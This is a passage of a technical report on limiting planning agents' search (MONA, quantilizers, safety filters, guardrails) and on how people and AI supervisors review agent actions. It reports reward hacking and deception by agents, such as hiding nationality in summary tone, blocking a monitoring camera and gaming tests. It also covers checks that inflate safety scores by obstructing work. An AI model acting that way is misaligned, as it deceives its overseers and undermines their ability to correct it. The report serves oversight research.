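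A slanted summary brings no reward until the second step uses it, and MONA does not pass that reward back to the first step. The monitor made little difference. In one run the team accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, which rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid nationality in the summary's tone.

### How the choice of approval can undo MONA

MONA works only if approval does not depend on the actual outcome. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version in which a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and approval for each summary depended on how well that decision turned out. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries to influence the frozen copy, and nationality affected the decisions again.

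If the overseer runs a perfect world model forward with the agent's own policy and approves whatever leads to a good predicted result, the agent has nearly the same incentives as in ordinary reinforcement learning. When the model is imperfect, this method also rewards actions whose results are worse than predicted. The overseer could instead judge whether an action would help them complete the task themselves, which is the safest arrangement but also the most restrictive. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be best for the overseer to predict how useful an action will be if the agent continues from there.

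A planner added after training can also undo MONA's benefit. If it compares ten-step plans by predicted reward, it can find the multi-step strategies that MONA never reinforced. To keep the restriction, the planner would have to look only one step ahead and score actions by predicted approval.

Designers also have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. MONA does not prevent an exploit that fits into one step, such as code that recognises the expected tests and prints the right answers. The robot needs only one decision to stop behind the wall and trigger the tag reader, so the overseer has to disapprove of that decision. The agent also still has a reason to make its actions look better to the overseer than they are.

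Longer horizons bring back both performance and risk. In a small grid world, an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. The agent could block the camera with one of the two boxes and then score with both. Agents that optimised a single step with good approval scores solved the task as intended. As the horizon grew, agents learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval scores, agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but even with a lot of noise there was a horizon at which they performed well without blocking the camera.

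Using MONA means giving up any strategy whose benefit the overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues say that Move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with it, and in January 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of the time. An AI trained with MONA could still exceed human performance if it is better than its overseer at finding single good steps, since recognising a good step is often easier than thinking of it. But MONA would also discard a legitimate two-step discovery, just as it discards the strategy of hiding the nationality.

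### Hard limits and safety filters

Some harms are specific enough that designers can forbid them outright. The simplest limits apply to the action itself, such as a maximum speed or a rule that a computer-using agent may not permanently delete files. These limits work even when the world model is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues point out that such limits suit well-understood settings, where designers know which actions are dangerous and there are few other ways to cause the same harm.

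A safety filter also checks consequences. It runs each candidate action through the world model, rejects those whose predicted future enters a forbidden state, and lets the planner choose among the rest. If no actions remain, the agent stops or asks for help. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), places such defences at two points. SafeDreamer, a planner, predicts safety costs alongside rewards and uses both when it compares plans. Shielding intervenes later, when the agent is about to act.

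*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) measured how much this kind of filter helps in artificial environments where the true consequences are known. Each environment had 10 or 20 variables that influenced one another. The agent chose among six actions, and an action was unsafe if it pushed a particular variable past a threshold within three steps. In a quarter of the episodes all six actions were unsafe, so the correct response was to decline to act.

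The table gives the rate of safety violations on a scale where 0 is the rate for a filter given the true rules, and 1 is the rate for a filter built on the assumption that nothing would change.

| World model used by the filter | 10 variables | 20 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prediction rule for each observed variable | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Best of three conventional models, with the action's direct effect supplied | 0.31 | 0.53 |
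| Separate rules for learned latent variables | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| The same latent model, with the action's direct effect supplied | 0.34 | 0.69 |

Latent variables are the internal numbers that a network uses to summarise what it observes. The filter that relied on them removed only about a third of the avoidable violations with 10 variables and a tenth with 20. When an action changed one observed variable, the model applied the change to the latent variable with the same index, although nothing in training ensured that the two represented the same thing. Madapathi attributes much of the shortfall to this mismatch. Supplying the action's direct effect from outside the model made up a good part of the shortfall.

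Even the filter given the true rules let through violations in 3.7% to 16% of episodes, depending on the environment, because its measurements were noisy and it could not predict random disturbances. These environments are far simpler than a hospital corridor. An earlier version of the work reported 36 times fewer violations than with a conventional model. Madapathi withdrew that figure after finding that the test only checked whether models could predict an action's immediate effect for values outside the training range. A useful test of a filter has to include harms that appear a few steps after the action.

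Latent states can also leave out the information needed to recognize a danger. Wang, Zhang and colleagues note that two situations may look the same for predicting reward but differ in something that determines which action is safe. Training a model like MuZero's to predict rewards, values and moves doesn't require it to record whether a bed is occupied if that never affected delivery times. If the model's internal state leaves this out, a filter that reads that state cannot reject a plan on the grounds that it would disturb the patient.

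Search makes the filter's mistakes more frequent than an ordinary test would suggest. Suppose a filter catches 99% of unsafe plans, and the planner considers 500 unsafe plans that all look better than any safe one. If the filter's misses are independent, about five get through, and there is a more than 99% chance that at least one does and the planner executes an unsafe plan. Uncertainty penalties and the round-trip check can remove some of the mispredicted plans first, but the team still has to measure the filter on plans that the search selects, not on a random sample.

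### LeCun's guardrails and Byrnes's objection

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who chairs the start-up AMI Labs, sees planning with constraints as a safer basis for AI than today's language models. In his lecture slides, LeCun (2024) calls for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He explicitly contrasts his approach with language models in a talk transcribed in the Language Log post *AMI not AGI?*. In LeCun's (2026) design, a world model predicts the results of possible actions, a search looks for actions that complete the task, and guardrail objectives impose safety constraints on that search.

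The case for this design is that a planner with guardrails checks the predicted consequences of each plan when it makes a decision, even if nobody has seen that plan before. Fine-tuning, by contrast, teaches a language model from examples which answers to avoid, and an unusual request may resemble none of those examples. Brown University (2026) quotes LeCun's view that choosing actions without being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous".

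The guarantee depends on how designers build the guardrail. If it is a term in the score, a large enough reward can outweigh it. A planner that loses 10 points for passing close to a bed and gains 12 for a faster delivery will pass close to the bed. A strict constraint rules out that plan however large the reward, provided the world model predicts the bed correctly.

Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, objects in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the design leaves the hardest part unsolved. He focuses on the architecture's intrinsic cost, which plays a role loosely like that of innate drives such as pain in humans. The planner works to keep this cost low, so the agent will be kind or controllable only if the cost function describes kindness or control correctly. Byrnes accepts that the architecture could lead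 to such an agent, but only if someone solves this hard technical problem.

Learning the objective from examples does not obviously solve this problem. Suppose the hospital trains a network to rate patients' comfort from camera images and adds the rating as a guardrail. The network is then another evaluator that the search can exploit. A planner that looks for high ratings may prefer routes on which the camera cannot see the patient, or situations in which a heavily sedated patient looks peaceful. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, concedes that the original architecture needs changing and suggests modifications that might address his points.

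LeCun's argument is strongest for narrow machines. A hospital can require the robot to stay two metres from every bed, and checking that constraint before every movement is better than relying on a trained policy to generalise. The rule does not cover noise, blocked emergency exits or anything else that nobody listed, and an agent with wider powers would need a far longer list. Madapathi's results also show that even a correct rule gives limited protection when the model predicts the relevant state badly. Planning with guardrails gives designers a good place to put safety requirements, but it is safe by design only if they can write those requirements and the world model is accurate enough to show when a plan would break them.

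### Choosing among the restrictions

Designers can combine these methods, but they have to recalculate the guarantees. Suppose a filter rejects 20% of the plans the trusted policy would produce, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 then chooses among the rest. Filtering makes each remaining plan 1.25 times as likely, so the limit on harm rises from 100 to 125 times the trusted policy's harm.

The table compares the methods on the three cases from the robot's first trip: a gap narrower than predicted, a goal that leaves out the patient, and a route better than the one people use.

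| Method | Model error | Flawed goal | Unfamiliar but sound action |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty towards human behaviour | Helps by keeping plans near familiar data, but a large enough overestimate outweighs it | Discourages exploits that people rarely show, less reliably in new situations | Allows it if the predicted advantage is large compared with λ |
| Quantilizer | Caps the expected harm at 1/q times that of trusted behaviour | Gives the same cap, if the goal leaves out only harms | Takes a one-in-10,000 action at most 1% of the time when q = 0.01 |
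| MONA | Does not correct predictions, and fails if approval relies on simulated results | Removes the training incentive for multi-step exploits, but not for single-step ones | Blocks it unless the overseer can see why each step helps |
| Filter on predicted states | Fails when the model misses the forbidden state | Stops only the harms that designers specified | Allows it if the predicted future is safe |
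| Fixed limit on actions | Works even if the model is wrong | Stops only the actions that designers ruled out | Allows it within the limit |

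## Choosing which actions people review and what they are shown

Even when its search is restricted, an agent will still choose some surprising actions that a person should judge before it takes them. An agent may make thousands of decisions a day, so nobody can approve them all. The team needs a rule for picking the few that people will review, and a way of presenting them that makes mistakes visible.

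### Four signals

Most planners already compute much of what such a rule needs.

| Signal | When it is present | What it misses when used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Low prior | The action's probability under the frozen reference policy is below the level that past review covered, such as 0.3% | Familiar actions that do harm in an unusual situation or in combination |
| Large predicted gain | The action's value estimate is far above that of the policy's usual choice | Harm that comes with a small gain, such as passing close to a patient's bed to save two seconds |
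| Disagreement between models | At least one separately trained world model ranks the usual choice higher | Mistakes that all the models share, and wrong goals, where every prediction may be correct |
| Irreversibility | The action is on a list, written by people, of things that nobody can cheaply undo | Reversible harm that nobody notices in time, and reversible steps that prepare an irreversible one |

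The reference policy has to stay frozen because distillation would otherwise raise the priors of the actions that most need review.

Each signal also stops many sound actions. A rule based on low priors alone would have stopped Move 37, and one based on irreversibility alone would keep interrupting routine work. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) simulated a back office in which agents reached a refund, an e-mail or some other irreversible action about 17 times per task.

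The signals work better together:

1. If the action is irreversible and any other signal is present, the agent waits for a person to decide.
2. If the action is reversible and at least two other signals are present, the agent goes ahead but keeps whatever it needs to undo the action. A person reviews it before the chance to undo it runs out.
3. People review a small random sample of everything else.

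If nobody knows whether an action is reversible, the team should treat it as irreversible.

Under this rule, the delivery robot would stop and ask before taking the unusual route past a sleeping patient, since nobody can undo waking someone up. It would not ask before stopping behind the wall to trigger the tag reader, because that action does no lasting damage, despite its low prior and large predicted gain. A reviewer would then find the desk empty. If the robot drove through the door as usual and hit someone standing behind it, none of the signals would have given a warning, so speed limits and sensors have to prevent such collisions.

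Suppose two signals each catch 80% of harmful actions and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. Flagging an action only when both signals fire would catch 64% of the harmful actions and wrongly flag 0.25% of the harmless ones. Flagging it when either fires would catch 96% and wrongly flag 9.75%. The rule therefore needs only one signal to flag an action where a mistake is permanent, and requires two where it isn't. Real signals are not independent, because unfamiliar actions tend to have low priors, inflated value estimates and disagreement between models together, so a team has to measure the combined rates on its own logs.

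### Why most flagged actions are harmless

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 200 are harmful. A flag catches 80% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It sends 5,150 actions to review, 160 harmful and 4,990 harmless, and misses the other 40 harmful actions. At two minutes per action, the reviews take about 172 hours, more than four working weeks for one person.

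Only one flagged action in 32 is harmful, so a reviewer who approves everything is right 97% of the time but prevents no harm. If more careful reviewers reject 70% of the harmful actions they see and 10% of the harmless ones, they stop 112 of the 200 harmful actions. They also block 499 harmless actions, some of which may be the discoveries that justified using search.

Reviewing only irreversible actions reduces the reviewers' workload. Suppose 10% of harmless actions and 60% of harmful ones are irreversible, and the flag works equally well on reversible and irreversible actions. Reviewers then spend 20 hours on 595 actions, of which 96, or about one in six, are harmful. However, the flag misses 24 irreversible harmful actions, and 80 reversible harmful ones go ahead without prior review, so the team has to find and undo those 80 later.

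The team could use some of the saved time to review the extra actions that a more sensitive flag would select. If that flag caught 95% of harmful actions and wrongly selected 20% of harmless ones, reviewers would see 2,110 irreversible actions, and only six irreversible harmful actions would pass.

These gains depend on harm being concentrated among irreversible actions. If only 10% of the harmful actions were irreversible, the original flag would send 515 actions to review, and still only one in 32 would be harmful. The 180 reversible harmful actions would go ahead without review. Before adopting the restriction, a team should therefore count how many of its past incidents were irreversible.

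### What to show the reviewer

The reviewer's question is whether the proposed action is better than what the agent would usually do, so the screen should show both. For the robot at the gap it might contain:

- **Proposed action:** go through the gap behind the cabinet.
- **Usual alternative:** go through the door.
- **Predicted consequences:** the parcel reaches the desk after 25 seconds through the gap and after 40 seconds through the door.
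- **Where the plans diverge:** both routes are the same for four seconds, then one turns right towards the cabinet.
- **Outside evidence:** the building plan gives the gap's width as 62 centimetres, the robot is 60 centimetres wide, and a corridor camera shows a bed on the far side.

Without the outside evidence, the gap looks like an easy choice. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call an agent's success verifiable if evidence outside the model's narrative can confirm it. The robot's predicted video of its arrival and its written explanation both come from the agent, so neither meets this standard. Camera images, the actual contents of a file, and a trial in a simulator that the agent cannot alter would be better evidence.

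Showing where the plans diverge keeps the comparison short. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) finds that the move sequences chess engines recommend are often too hard for most players to follow. If a planner looks 30 steps ahead, two full plans contain 60 predicted states. A reviewer mainly needs to see the step where the plans diverge and the first later difference that matters to people, with the rest available on request.

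*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends asking people to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, because people tend to agree with a recommendation they have already seen. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes a similar design, in which a player picks a move before hearing an adviser's suggestion. Comparing that pick with the player's final move shows whether the advice changed the decision. The robot's reviewer could look at both routes and write down what might go wrong with each before seeing the agent's choice and value estimates. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for irreversible actions.

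Reviewers may see a good option and not choose it. The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas improved by 6 to 42 percentage points, but in the final round they chose AlphaZero's move in only 42% to 58% of the puzzles. Schut and colleagues noticed that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then played a different one.

### When the adviser knows more than the judge

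A person who reviews a strong planner may be judging advice from a system more knowledgeable than they are. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this situation with 192 people, who each answered four questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants could question GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, for as long as they liked. They knew it was usually but not always right. Its direct answer was correct on three of each person's four questions.

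Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by accepting all its answers. On the question the model got wrong, 72 of the 192 participants still reached the right answer. In 20 of these conversations the model had switched to the right answer, and in 40 the participants noticed contradictions in its answers or pieced the right answer together from several questions.

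Half of the participants first read arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but did not help significantly overall. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Giving reviewers more time and material may therefore make them more confident in a mistaken approval.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. An agent that explains why its plan is good acts much like a consultant.

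In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. The judges chose between two statements before and after the exchange, and the team balanced the groups so that about half started with a false belief about the topic.

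| Procedure with human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, single judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements with debate were statistically significant, but the debate groups also started lower, so they had more room to improve. A single judge who is right 57.6% of the time is not much better than a coin toss. Discussion after the debate did not help, since accuracy was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. For the most serious decisions, a team could therefore collect several independent votes before reviewers discuss the case. Across the debate and discussion groups, judgements made with at least 85 out of 100 confidence were right 75% of the time, so a reviewer's low confidence is a good reason to ask someone else.

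*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study with human judges, supports the same conclusion. It reports that debate raised accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%.

The comparison matters more as agents improve. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human judges became more accurate when skilled people replaced weak AI systems as debaters, but less accurate when skilled people replaced them as consultants. A better planner may likewise produce more persuasive arguments for its bad plans. Adding a second model to argue for the usual alternative could help, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which success fell in all four oversight games, including debate, as the overseen system grew stronger.

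AI judges gave less consistent results. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that when the stronger models could choose which answer to defend, weaker AI judges accepted wrong answers less often after a debate than after a consultancy. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. On the COVID-19 claims, AI judges that imitated people of particular backgrounds reached 78.5%, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. A team that wants to use an AI judge has to test that judge on the kind of decision the team needs judged.

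All of these experiments concern factual questions. Chess comes closer to choosing an action. *Deception Chess* describes a game in which a weak player, Alex, faced a computer with advice from three stronger players. One adviser was honest, and the other two were secretly trying to make Alex lose. Alex won, but gave one of the dishonest advisers a 70% chance of being the honest one.

Alex concentrated on judging the moves instead of the advisers, and avoided positions that seemed risky. Alex's success was partly luck, because the dishonest advisers mostly gave good advice early on to win trust, and the computer's game collapsed before one of them could exploit that trust. That adviser also invented a threat to the queen that turned out to be real. In a second game, a beginner with advisers rated about 1900 ran short of time, followed a dishonest suggestion and lost. Two games prove little,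 but they support showing reviewers an action's consequences before asking them to trust its source.

### How developers oversee agents in practice

Reviewers at work have much less time for each proposal than participants in these experiments, and see far fewer bad ones. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. Twelve worked for the same company, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks.

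The developers put much of their effort into limiting what the agent could touch and drafting plans with it before it started, and into reviewing the finished code. They rarely watched it work, and when they looked at its log or reasoning, they mostly skimmed. To cope with the volume of code, many assumed that the agent had followed its plan or that code that passed the tests was correct.

Some developers trusted the agent most in areas they knew least about. One said he usually had to trust the model when it used a library he didn't know. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, though agreement is weak evidence of correctness if both learned from similar data. Interviews can show that developers take these shortcuts, but not how many errors the shortcuts let through.

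Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite signs that it is wrong. A related problem is approval fatigue, in which people who face a long series of requests stop paying attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues argue that working with agents also erodes the skills that oversight requires, because people get less practice at the task itself. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and gives no error rate for reviewers of agents.

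If developers reward an agent for every plan that people approve, it may learn to write short, confident plans that a tired reviewer will accept. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend checking approvals against an independent measure of quality. They also suggest grouping related actions into one review, scheduling breaks, and having people regularly do the task without AI. For example, a hospital could ask its reviewers to drive the robot by remote control for an hour a week.

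### Supervising agents with other AI systems

AI supervisors don't get tired, so teams may want them to check actions before people do. Canale and Soulis tested five AI supervisors, but no human reviewers, on 87 recorded runs from their simulated back office, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. The supervisor saw each irreversible action before the agent took it, did not know how the run would end, and could replace one action per run. They then restored the simulation to the moment of the replacement and let the agent continue five times with the new action and five times with the original.

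Every supervisor intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, but even the best one, Gemini 3.8 Flash, raised the success rate of those runs by only 45.5 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash also intervened in 2 of the 25 good runs, and GPT-6 Luna intervened in 8. These false alarms did little damage because the agent usually completed the task anyway.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where most runs succeed. If only one run in 500 were going to fail, a supervisor that intervened in 8% of good runs would raise about 40 false alarms for every real failure. A person who had to review each alarm would again be approving nearly everything.

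The experiment also compared supervising a run live with correcting it after it had failed. When GPT-6.1 Sol saw a complete run and knew that it had failed, replacing a single action raised the success rate by 45.2 points. Supervising the same runs live raised it by only 30.6 points. The live supervisor often intervened early by making the agent read a document, but the agent could still repeat its mistake afterward. The other three supervisors tested both ways showed no significant gap. Teams should therefore test supervisors on live decisions, since skill at correcting past failures may not carry over.

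Other AI supervisors rely on a world model's predictions. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three arrangements, again without human reviewers. The agent worked without predictions, could ask for them, or had its actions blocked if a check predicted bad consequences. The table gives scores out of 100, first for staying within safety rules and then for completing digital office tasks.

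| Agent | No predictions | Optional predictions | Predictions can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8, 83.6 | 73.4, 84.4 | 85.1, 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5, 88.1 | 70.1, 88.2 | 72.2, 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4, 85.7 | 62.5, 84.2 | 74.5, 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5, 89.8 | 75.1, 83.3 | 78.3, 85.2 |

Blocking improved the safety score of all four agents here but used 6.3 times as many tokens. In simulated household tasks, it used 3.2 times as many, and the share of tasks that could be confirmed as safely completed rose for one agent and fell for the other three.

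Zhao and colleagues then replaced the predictions with misleading ones to test whether their content mattered. Irrelevant explanations raised Qwen's safety score by 3.5 points compared with real ones, but lowered task completion by 10.5 points. Reversed predictions raised the safety score to 90.1 and lowered completion to 13.7. A check can therefore score well on safety mainly because it obstructs the agent. A human reviewer who rejects almost everything could produce the same result, so a count of prevented violations is not enough to judge a review.

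Reassuring predictions carry a different risk, because an agent may act on them without further checks. In some recorded runs, an agent did this after receiving a prediction of zero risk. The predictors also tended to miss more dangers when predicting further ahead, even where their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Accuracy is a poor measure when danger is rare. In the earlier example with 200 harmful actions in 100,000, a predictor that labelled every action safe would be 99.8% accurate but miss all 200.

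Leaving the agent to decide when to consult a world model is also unreliable. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI models the option of simulating actions before taking them. In the interactive tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were correct. Some agents still used it in fewer than 1% of cases, and most did worse on average with access to it. The agents mainly struggled to decide when to simulate and how to interpret the result. The study did not test human reviewers. The decision to stop and check should therefore come from a rule outside the agent, such as the four signals.

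### What approving a plan leaves unchecked

Approving a plan in advance takes less time than reviewing each action, but some errors appear only when the plan is carried out. Suppose a reviewer approves "take the parcel through the right-hand opening and leave it on the desk". The plan doesn't specify how fast the robot will go, whether its motor will wake the patient, or what it will do if the desk is full. If the robot meets an obstacle and replans, nobody will have approved the new plan.

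Even a single approved step can hide an important choice. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a test from software projects in which small code changes altered the documented behaviour but passed all existing tests. In one example, a program was supposed to count an answer as correct only if it matched exactly, but the altered version also accepted answers with a similar meaning. A plan to "score the answers and run the tests" would describe both versions.

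Sun and colleagues asked eight AI models to find such changes, either from the original files or from evidence organised into linked groups of conditions, operations and results. Every model did at least as well with the organised evidence on all three of the test's scores, although no score exceeded 0.73 out of 1. The study did not measure whether organising the evidence makes human reviewers more accurate.

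Checking the next action thoroughly doesn't cover the rest of the task either. Zhao and colleagues also ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment, so the agent received the action's real consequences instead of a prediction. Qwen's safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions, and violations still occurred later in the runs.

An approval should therefore come with conditions. The robot's approval might apply to one route, below a set speed and only while the corridor is empty, and lapse if the robot replans or its sensors contradict the predicted state. Afterwards, someone should compare what the agent did with the approved plan, using records that the agent did not write. If the reviewer relies on the agent's summary of its own work, they may only be comparing the agent's plan with the agent's account of following it.

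### Testing the review with planted cases

A team also needs to know how often its review fails. Planting cases whose correct answer is known reveals this much sooner than random sampling. In the original base-rate example, 40 harmful actions remain among 94,850 unflagged ones, so a random sample of 1,000 has only a 34% chance of containing any.

1. **Collect faults and sound surprises.** The faults should include plans that failed when executed, plans that met the stated goal but failed a second measure, and summaries that leave out an important step. The sound surprises should be low-prior actions that worked when executed and passed the second measure.

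2. **Make the two groups look alike.** They should have similar priors, value estimates and lengths, and come from the same agents. In the back-office test, 18 of the 25 successful runs came from an agent that produced none of the failing ones, so a supervisor could in principle have scored well by recognising its style. Canale and Soulis added successful runs from the other agents and found no sign of this.

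3. **Insert them into ordinary work.** Make sure that approving a planted action does not execute it. Put some cases in before the flag and others directly into the review queue, which gives separate rates for the flag and the reviewers. If the flag catches 80% of faults and reviewers reject 70% of those they see, the whole process stops 56%. Keep planted cases rare, because reviewers may become more alert if they meet faults often.

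4. **Report both kinds of success.** Give the share of faults that reviewers reject and the share of sound surprises that they approve. Someone who rejects everything scores 100% on faults and zero on surprises. Compare the reviewers with a simple rule as well, such as approving whatever a second world model also prefers. If they do no better than the rule, their time would be better spent elsewhere.

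5. **Find out why reviewers missed a fault.** *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes how often a check passes a false claim from how often a person carries out the check incorrectly. To separate the two, give the missed case to a rested expert with the same screen and plenty of time. If the expert also approves it, the screen probably lacks the necessary evidence. If the expert rejects it, the cause is more likely to be time pressure, fatigue or training.

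6. **Use enough cases.** If reviewers reject 40 of 50 planted faults, their true rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. A comparison between two screen designs would need several hundred faults to detect a difference of ten points reliably.

7. **Repeat the test under working conditions.** Run it late in a shift, after the search budget changes, and whenever the agent gets a new world model. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed fault could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that monitoring reviewers can turn into workplace surveillance, and that people may start working towards the measure. If a hospital paid a bonus for every planted fault a reviewer caught, the reviewer could earn more by rejecting every unusual route, and the sound surprises would reveal it.
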